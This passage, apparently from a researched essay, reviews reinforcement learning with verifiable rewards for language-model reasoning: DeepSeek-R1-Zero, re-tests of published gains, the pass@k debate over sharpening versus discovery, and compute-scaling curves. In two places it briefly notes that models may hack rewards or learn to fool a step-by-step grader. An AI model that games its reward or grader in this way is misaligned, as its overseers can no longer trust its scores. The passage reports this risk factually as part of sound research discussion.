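Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. After pretraining, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that stage, arguing that human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with no advice on how to reason.

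DeepSeek trained the model using GRPO with two rule-based rewards. One was for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and the other was for putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as a judge because it feared reward hacking during a long training run.

The January 2025 preprint reports that R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised paper, published in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the final figure as 77.9%.

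The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Guo and colleagues found that the frequency of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after about 8,000 steps. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length, and accuracy jumped. Here too, some of the gain came from more computation per answer. Accuracy on the easier problems in the MATH collection levelled off early at 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%, so the later improvement came mainly from the harder problems.

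The 15.6% starting point exaggerates the gain, because a raw base model is poor at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero beat the base model by about 62 points but V3 by only about 39. A 39-point gain is still very large, and better pretraining cannot explain it because R1-Zero and V3 share a base.

The gain was also narrow. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, where V3 scored 86.1%, and 12.2% on a code-editing benchmark, where V3 scored 49.6%. To make the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 and which scored 79.2%. On a benchmark of real software repairs,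 R1 scored only 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributed this to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking each attempt took too long.

R1-Zero's training run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost roughly $202,000, not counting the base model or earlier experiments. This low cost left a lot of room for bigger runs, which supports the case for scaling. But many labs could have paid that much years earlier, so something other than reinforcement learning compute must have been missing, either the right recipe or a good enough base model.

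### Which gains survive re-testing

After R1, many research groups applied similar training to small open models and reported gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that much of this evidence was too noisy to trust. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Models also pick tokens partly at random, so scores depend on the random seed, the number that sets those choices. When the researchers ran nine models with 20 seeds each, pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points from the seed alone. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8.

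Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under standard conditions, averaging scores over ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1, after reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
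| DeepScaleR, after reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero, after reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting point) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero, after reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

R1-Distill is a small model that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. Further reinforcement learning mostly did not measurably improve it, and the gains of 10 to 15 points that the Open-RS developers had reported disappeared. The exception was DeepScaleR, whose 8-point lead on AIME 2024 is about three times the standard error of the difference, based on the reported spread between seeds.

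Base models did improve significantly, but often no more than they would have with instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers). Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on the following year's contest, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Open Reasoner Zero's gains were the most consistent, and it beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of six benchmarks.

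Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning at this scale. OpenThinker2, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning from a larger model, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025. The larger reasoning models that supply such examples got their skill from reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't really count against it.

The study did not test o1 or R1-Zero, and its objections do little to weaken their main results. A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is several times larger than any effect the study measured, and DeepSeek averaged its results over 64 attempts at each AIME question. DeepSeek concedes that reworded versions of older test problems may have slipped into its pretraining data, but R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, whose problems came out after its training. o1 solved 80% of the same contest and V3 about 22%. Only the small gains deserve suspicion, including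 differences of a point or two on a single benchmark between curricula for training on harder problems.

### A new paradigm or an old method that began to work

Few of the ideas behind these models were new. The introduction to *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, Sequoia Capital's interview with three of o1's developers, calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many labs. Long reasoning with automatic checking also came before o1. According to *Test-time compute*, an online history of the subject, in May 2023 Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used a second model to score every step. Picking the best-scoring solution gave a good result, 78.2% on MATH, but they used the scores only to select solutions, not to train GPT-4.

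Guo and colleagues give several reasons why such ingredients had yielded less before:

- Grading each step is difficult, because it is often unclear what counts as a step or whether a half-finished argument is correct. A model can also learn to fool the grader.
- DeepSeek's own earlier reinforcement learning relied heavily on supervised examples, which are slow to collect.
- PPO, the standard algorithm, did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, though careful tuning nearly closed the gap. Its usual penalty for drifting from the original model may also discourage long answers.

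These are real obstacles, but removing them was engineering more than invention. DeepSeek had published GRPO in 2024, before it built R1. The other change was the base model, and DeepSeek's results depended on it heavily:

| Base model | AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| An unnamed 7-billion-parameter model, and one with 16 billion | No meaningful improvement |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, pretrained for maths | 22.3% (7.9% for the instruction-tuned version) |
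| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | 77.9% |

The last three runs each lasted around 10,000 steps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the base model, because the training problems and model designs also differed. The Qwen2-Math result also shows that a small model could learn with the right pretraining. Still, roughly the same recipe went from producing no useful gains to producing dramatic ones as the base model improved. Part of the reason is probably that GRPO learns nothing from problems a model fails on every attempt, and a weak model has more of them. Guo and colleagues also saw their small models repeat themselves as answers got longer, so these models could not have used long reasoning even when training encouraged it.

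The base model may have mattered because it had already learned some reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by those models, which is a fair reason to doubt that R1-Zero discovered its methods from scratch. This explanation cannot explain the Qwen2-Math-7B result, because that model came out in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public.

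Writers who call o1 a new paradigm, such as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, are comparing it with pretraining, and in that comparison the label seems right. Compared with earlier reinforcement learning on language models, though, R1-Zero was closer to an old method that had begun to work. Pachocki takes this view of the field in general, seeing new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" that tend to come with access to more compute. His view suits OpenAI's strategy of buying compute, but DeepSeek's experiments fit it fairly well.

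The breakthrough account is right that scaling pretraining alone would not have produced the climb of 2024. To turn strong base models into reasoning models, researchers had to drop the step-by-step graders and the worked examples, and let answers run to thousands of tokens when standard practice discouraged it. But that insight may not have been rare. The wording of Guo and colleagues suggests that they ran the Qwen2-Math experiment before OpenAI announced o1. If so, two labs arrived at much the same method independently and at about the same time, which is easier to explain if better base models had put it within reach of anyone who tried.

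## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

If R1-Zero depended on a strong base model, the base model may also limit how far reinforcement learning can go. The strongest technical objection to the scaling account is that RLVR only teaches a model to find reliably what it could already find by chance. Researchers call this sharpening, in contrast to discovery, in which a model learns to solve problems it previously couldn't. If RLVR only sharpens, pretraining sets a ceiling, and a steep climb has to flatten as the model approaches it.

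A higher pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, could mean that reinforcement learning taught the model to solve new problems or that it made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 is consistent with either explanation. Experimenters therefore give the base model and the trained model hundreds of attempts at each problem and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained one when both get 256 attempts, training probably made the model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it can solve.

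### Estimating pass@k

Making k attempts once and checking whether any is correct gives a very noisy estimate. The standard method makes a larger number of attempts, n, counts the correct ones, c, and computes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n contain no correct answer. With 8 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, that chance is 15/70, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The shortcut 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 68%, and is too low on average. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all its problems.

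Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Take a benchmark of two problems, with 1,000 attempts at each:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, easier problem | 400 | 800 |
| Correct attempts, harder problem | 10 | 1 |
| Average pass@1 | 20.5% | 40.05% |
| Average pass@256 | 97.4% | 62.8% |

The easier problem has a pass@256 of practically 100% for both models, so doubling its success rate adds nothing to that score. On the harder problem, pass@256 falls from 94.9% to 25.6%. The new model is therefore twice as good for a user who asks once, but worse for one who can make 256 attempts and check them all. On a graph of pass@k against k, the two models' curves cross.

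### The case for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in almost all their tests. For mathematics, they tested Llama and Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of these models that other groups had trained with RLVR. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, with k as high as 1,024 on some of them. They also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with pictures.

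The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models with especially strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but still fell behind as k increased. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

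Other checks also suggested that reinforcement learning did not take the model beyond its base. The AIME problems that the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have produced them itself, although this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written reasoning, scored well above its base at every k.

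Even if this ceiling is real, the trained models were far below it. Yue and colleagues measured the gap for six reinforcement learning algorithms by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On test problems similar to the training problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. If a lab knew how to close that gap, it could get a very large rise in ordinary scores from sharpening alone.

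*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls the limit a "coverage wall". The researchers trained Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO and gave the models 64 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. They compared each model at its own best temperature, because trained models often do best at a different temperature from their base models. Training enabled the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they examined most closely, to solve two new problems in a sample of the training set and no new ones in the test set.

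To find out why, they had a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, mark whether each solution included the necessary steps and whether the model carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model usually had a workable plan, and GRPO mainly helped models carry out their plans without mistakes. In an artificial task built to mimic this situation, reinforcement learning could break through the wall, provided that the model explored new actions and could apply them to problems with a similar structure. But 64 attempts is a small number for locating a limit, and a half-billion-parameter model could already plan solutions to most of these high-school problems, which left little planning for reinforcement learning to discover.

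A fairer test needs problems that the base model cannot solve. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, started with 53,682 competition-style problems and removed those with ambiguous or hard-to-check answers. They then dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model could solve in 16 attempts, took a random sample of the rest, and kept those whose answers a stronger model could reproduce. They gave a range of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. The resulting benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model failed every time, including 41 that none of the eleven base models solved. The problems are not especially hard by human standards, with a median difficulty rating of 4 out of 10.

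For each trained model, the test uses only the problems that its own base model never solved:

| Trained model | Type of training | Problems its base never solved | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 2 (1.5B) | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 |
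| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 |

Luck may partly explain the smallest numbers. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and another 1,024 attempts would probably include a success even without training. Such luck doesn't explain the distilled models' results well. The comparison with distillation is imperfect because the base models and training data differ, but it suggests that small models can learn to solve many of these problems, and that reinforcement learning hits a ceiling because its exploration doesn't find the solutions.

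### The case for discovery

Those who think reinforcement learning discovers new abilities reply that the early experiments trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA made this argument in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on several kinds of task, and reported that it solved problems its base model could not. Wen and colleagues say that Liu's team saw new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k. The two Nemotron models in the table come from this project.

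Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University try to say when each side is right. They accept that RLVR mostly sharpens when answers are limited to about 8,000 tokens, the training problems are all alike, and the reward is 0 or 1. Under those conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever already works, so successful solutions become more common and alternatives disappear.

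On their account, discovery comes from chaining skills that the model already has. Many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. A long attempt that proposes an answer, checks it, rejects it and tries again is more likely to end correctly, so training rewards it, and chains get longer. Suppose a base model follows a wrong answer with a proper check only one time in ten. It would then do so five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts, but after training it might do so routinely. The base model already had each skill in the chain but almost never produced the whole chain, which may solve problems that no short attempt could.

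Lucky guesses may also inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 maths problems, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which the base model cannot have seen in pretraining.

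Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem and read some solutions by hand. They could judge six of the AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and five of the six had at least one sound solution. Six problems are too few to settle much, but an AI judge may be biased toward the style of a trained model's reasoning. The gap also disappeared on the easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

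Programming avoids the problem of lucky guesses, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained with RLVR on top of a distilled model, stayed ahead of that model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Yue and colleagues had tested a different model on the same benchmark and found the usual crossing, with the base model overtaking the trained one as the number of attempts grew. So guessing explains part of the disagreement in maths, but it can't explain all of it.

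### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating noise as a result. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the estimates at k = 100 and k = 101 use the same attempts, so a trained model may appear worse than its base model over a long range of k because of a single chance result. Yang re-tested nine public RLVR models with a method that requires clear evidence of both an early gain and a later loss. Only one model passed, narrowly, and it failed after correcting for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. All four appeared to cross, at values of k between 25 and 74, but three of the crossings could be due to chance.

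The limit on answer length also matters. Base models tend to ramble, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model behind DeepScaleR hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR itself. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. In programming, two trained models scored worse than their base at every k up to 64 with a limit of 2,000 tokens, but showed no loss with a limit of 8,000.

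Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 attempts each and a 32,000-token limit:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Clear crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

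Crossings do happen, but they are small and not universal. They come from losses on particular problems rather than a general decline on hard ones. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Across the benchmark, ProRL's model no longer solved 33 problems that its base could sometimes solve, and it solved about 11 that its base never solved in 128 attempts. On the problems it no longer solved, the model usually settles on one wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to nine of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

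Some of these losses must be due to chance, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 yields no successes in 128 attempts about 37% of the time. Chance does not explain a fall from 14 successes to none, or the problems that still had no successes after thousands more attempts. After RLVR, a model apparently solves a few problems that it couldn't before and fails on slightly more that it could, and pass@k measures only the net change.

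*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by studying the training process. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it can displace rare solutions to other problems. Most of the training in an ordinary run is on problems like this. During standard training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in the run, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

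They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. Under GRPO the model learns nothing from such problems, as the mixed-group calculation showed, but this version penalised wrong attempts even when all eight were wrong, which shifts probability to answers the model has not yet tried. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, though by less than half a point except on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more questions out of 30. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw therefore seems to result from which problems drive a run's updates. These results are much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can raise the ceiling by a lot.

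Cai and colleagues compared plain RLVR with a curriculum that adds teacher solutions to 20 problems per round, using five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points.

Training length explains less than the ProRL argument suggests. ProRL's own model falls below its base model in Yang's test, and the longer-trained version solved only two more MATH-Beyond problems than the first. When Chen and colleagues increased training from 5 passes through the problems to 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. More training on the same problems seems mainly to produce sharpening. The scaling account needs prolonged training on a supply of new and harder problems to work, and none of these experiments isolates that effect.

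Model size may matter more. In Yang's table, the 1.5-billion-parameter models cross and the 7-billion-parameter models don't, but their training recipes also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What small open models can show about frontier training

Small models are good for finding mechanisms because anyone can train the same base model several ways and make thousands of attempts with each version. Yang did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. Training the model to imitate written solutions to 1,405 problems left it 24 problems ahead. So a standard GRPO run can reduce the number of problems a small model is able to solve in many attempts, and more sampling doesn't eliminate the deficit. But the deficit is about half a percentage point, and by 4,096 attempts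 it is within the margin of error. The runs also lasted only 100 updates, compared with about 10,000 for DeepSeek's.

It is much harder to infer a limit on frontier systems from such results. Frontier training starts from much stronger base models and can include tools, long tasks with feedback along the way, and solutions written by people, whereas most of these experiments use a single unaided answer to a maths question. Yue and colleagues name continued scaling and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limits they found. Few outsiders can check whether frontier systems have gone past them, because labs rarely release the base models behind their best systems, and the test takes a lot of computing even at small scale. MATH-Beyond took more than 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips.

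*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the public experiment closest to frontier scale. They applied reinforcement learning to a base model with one trillion parameters, without any worked examples, and tracked pass@1024 early in training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovery comes first and sharpening follows, within a limit set by pretraining. The early rise counts against the strict claim that RLVR never expands what a model can solve. The plateau is harder to interpret, because pass@1024 also levels off when a benchmark has few unsolved problems left.

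A comparison from the same project suggests that a model exploring on its own can learn much less than it is capable of learning. A 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.2% on AIME 2024 through the first stage of reinforcement learning, but 86.2% when it instead imitated reasoning from a trained expert model. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% through the first stage. As in DeepSeek's experiments, the base model clearly affects how much a model can discover through reinforcement learning alone.

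### From one success in a million to one in two

Sharpening can be valuable whether or not the result counts as a new capability. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. The average number of tokens needed to get a correct answer falls from 10 billion to 20,000. The trained model is also useful without a checker, because agreement among a few attempts is decent evidence that their answer is correct. Before training, nobody could pick out the one correct answer in a million by hand.

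Such a change would still count as discovery by the standard of these experiments. A success rate of one in a million gives a pass@1024 of about 0.1%, so the base model would almost certainly fail the problem in every study described here. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem therefore means little without specifying how many attempts it is allowed.

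Sharpening a model's skill at the parts of a task can also amount to discovering how to do the whole. If a task needs ten independent steps and the model has a one-in-a-million chance at each, it will finish the task about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, so in practice never. If training raises the success rate of each step to one half, the model will finish about once in 1,024 attempts. A large training run can then produce complete successes, so reinforcement learning can start to improve performance on the whole task directly. This is the best answer to the ceiling objection, because the ceiling rises whenever sharpened skills combine into something the base model would never have produced.

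However, RLVR could hardly make the jump from a one-in-a-million success rate in a single stage, because only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. The scaling account therefore depends at least as much on a supply of easier problems along the way as on compute.

The rare solutions that RLVR loses also have practical value. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that extra attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, so a model that loses these rare solutions becomes less useful for search even as its pass@1 improves. That tradeoff is good for everyday questions but worse for work such as the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, where one correct proof is enough and a proof checker can discard the failures.

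## Measured returns to more reinforcement learning

A lab deciding whether to run ten times more RLVR needs to know how much better the model will get. There was little public evidence on this until late 2025, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) described the field as "more art than science" in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Working mostly at Meta, they used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to measure the returns, and developed a recipe called ScaleRL.

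### The curve of a single recipe

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured its success rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, and R₀ is the score before training. A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and the exponent B sets how steep the climb is.

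In an invented example, a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 70%, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 2.

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 20.8% | |
| 250 | 22.9% | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 30.0% | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 15.0 |
| 2,000 | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| 4,000 | 67.1% | 7.1 |
| 8,000 | 69.2% | 2.2 |
| 16,000 | 69.8% | 0.6 |

The method is the same in every row. But if the lab doubled its compute every three months, an outsider would see almost no progress for three months, then a rise from 23% to 60% over nine months, then a slowdown nearly to a halt. The outsider could easily credit the rise to a new idea.

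The real runs are better evidence for the curve's steep middle and plateau than for its slow start. In most runs, the score rose quickly and almost linearly during roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues excluded from their fits. A slow start is more likely when the model begins with almost no successes to learn from.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half put the ceiling at 64.5% and closely matched the second half. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, wrongly put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same data. An S-curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also matched the rest of the run, which continued to 45,000 GPU-hours.

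This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but the test was easier than it sounds. By the fitted values, the 8-billion-parameter model had made about 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added only about 5% of that gain, so the forecast's accuracy depended mostly on estimating the plateau correctly.

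### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling belongs to one recipe, one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 61% | 64.5% |
| Limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
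| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 71% |

Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 2 points. The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, also changed the ceiling in early comparisons. Other choices, such as how the program averages losses, how it scales advantages and whether it penalises long answers, mostly affected how fast the model reached it.

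Raising the performance ceiling can slow training at first. With the longer answer limit, C_mid rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so a lab that compared the two settings in a short trial would have picked the worse one. The larger model, Scout, didn't have this drawback and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller model used.

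Khatri and colleagues also undid the choices in the finished recipe one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time nearly all the ceilings were within the margin of error, and the runs differed mainly in speed. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model once everything else was in place, though it still helped Scout.

The precision fix fits neither account well. If the fitted curve is right, extra compute alone would never have taken the earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. But storing numbers more precisely doesn't change what a model learns from, and it is hard to call it a new paradigm. ScaleRL as a whole combines methods that other groups had already published. Its results fit a version of the scaling account in which engineers keep removing obstacles as the runs get bigger.

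The results give much less support to the idea that harder problems drive the climb, because the study barely tested it. More compute meant more passes through the same 53,000 problems. The only curriculum dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, and never added harder ones. Khatri and colleagues say that curriculum mainly affects speed, although dropping easy problems did raise the ceiling in their early comparison. A bigger model and longer answers also raised the ceiling, so they are rival explanations for the gains that people credit to reinforcement learning.

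### Bigger models and better pretraining

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of model size by training 63 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They found that the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant

If k were 0.1, an invented value, each tenfold increase in compute would cut errors by about a fifth, from 50% to 40% and then to 32%. Larger models have a higher k, so the same increase cuts their errors by a larger fraction. This advantage levels off beyond 32 billion parameters. At smaller compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because each step took less compute, so it could be trained for more steps.

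A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest one's performance well, and the same formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But after the same training, the biggest Llama peaked at about 50% accuracy on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the biggest Qwen.

Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training fixed, going through a smaller set of problems 25 times did no noticeable harm, while going through it 100 times caused overfitting. Reusing problems therefore eases the shortage of checkable problems, but not the shortage of hard ones. Models that improved at maths improved little at programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

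This formula has no ceiling short of a perfect score, which seems to contradict ScaleRL, but the studies probably cover different parts of the same curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an S-curve is nearly straight before it starts to flatten, so steady gains in a short run cannot reveal where the ceiling is.

Shen and colleagues studied how pretraining affects the returns to reinforcement learning, using chess because a full sweep of both stages is practical there. They pretrained small language models on human games, trained them to imitate written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations, pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning well. Models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement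 learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

A better base model starts higher and then improves faster, even if the lab doesn't change its reinforcement learning recipe, so people can easily mistake it for better reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of a fixed budget to devote to reinforcement learning depends on the budget's size. For a model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

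### Production models and agent tasks

Public measurements from large production models are rare. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on training problems as reinforcement learning continued, and smooth improvement on tasks outside the training set. Microsoft AI reports similar log-linear gains for MAI-Thinking-1. Neither company has an incentive to report a plateau, but the two reports at least show that log-linear gains occur in large production models as well as small open ones.

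Predictions are less reliable outside maths. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves and log-linear curves to results from models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, and found that forecast accuracy depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. After training on the same maths problems, the Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks in other fields.

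There may be no single quantity to scale when training agents. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides training data into tasks, environments and trajectories (the recorded sequences of actions), and finds that this division is necessary to predict what a given allocation of training resources will achieve. Ten times more attempts in the same few environments is not equivalent to ten times more environments.

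The widest-ranging forecasts come from small game-playing agents that are not language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They ranked the agents by Elo, the chess rating system, treating each level as a contest that the higher-scoring agent wins. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead would beat the one trained with a tenth of the compute nearly 80% of the time.

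The fitted laws held for runs up to 100 times larger, but only when performance was measured in Elo. Fits to the average game score, the more common measure, didn't extrapolate. In Craftax, the best model size also didn't rise steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. A lab that applies reinforcement learning to a new kind of work therefore can't assume it will see the smooth curves found in maths.

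### Ord's exchange rate

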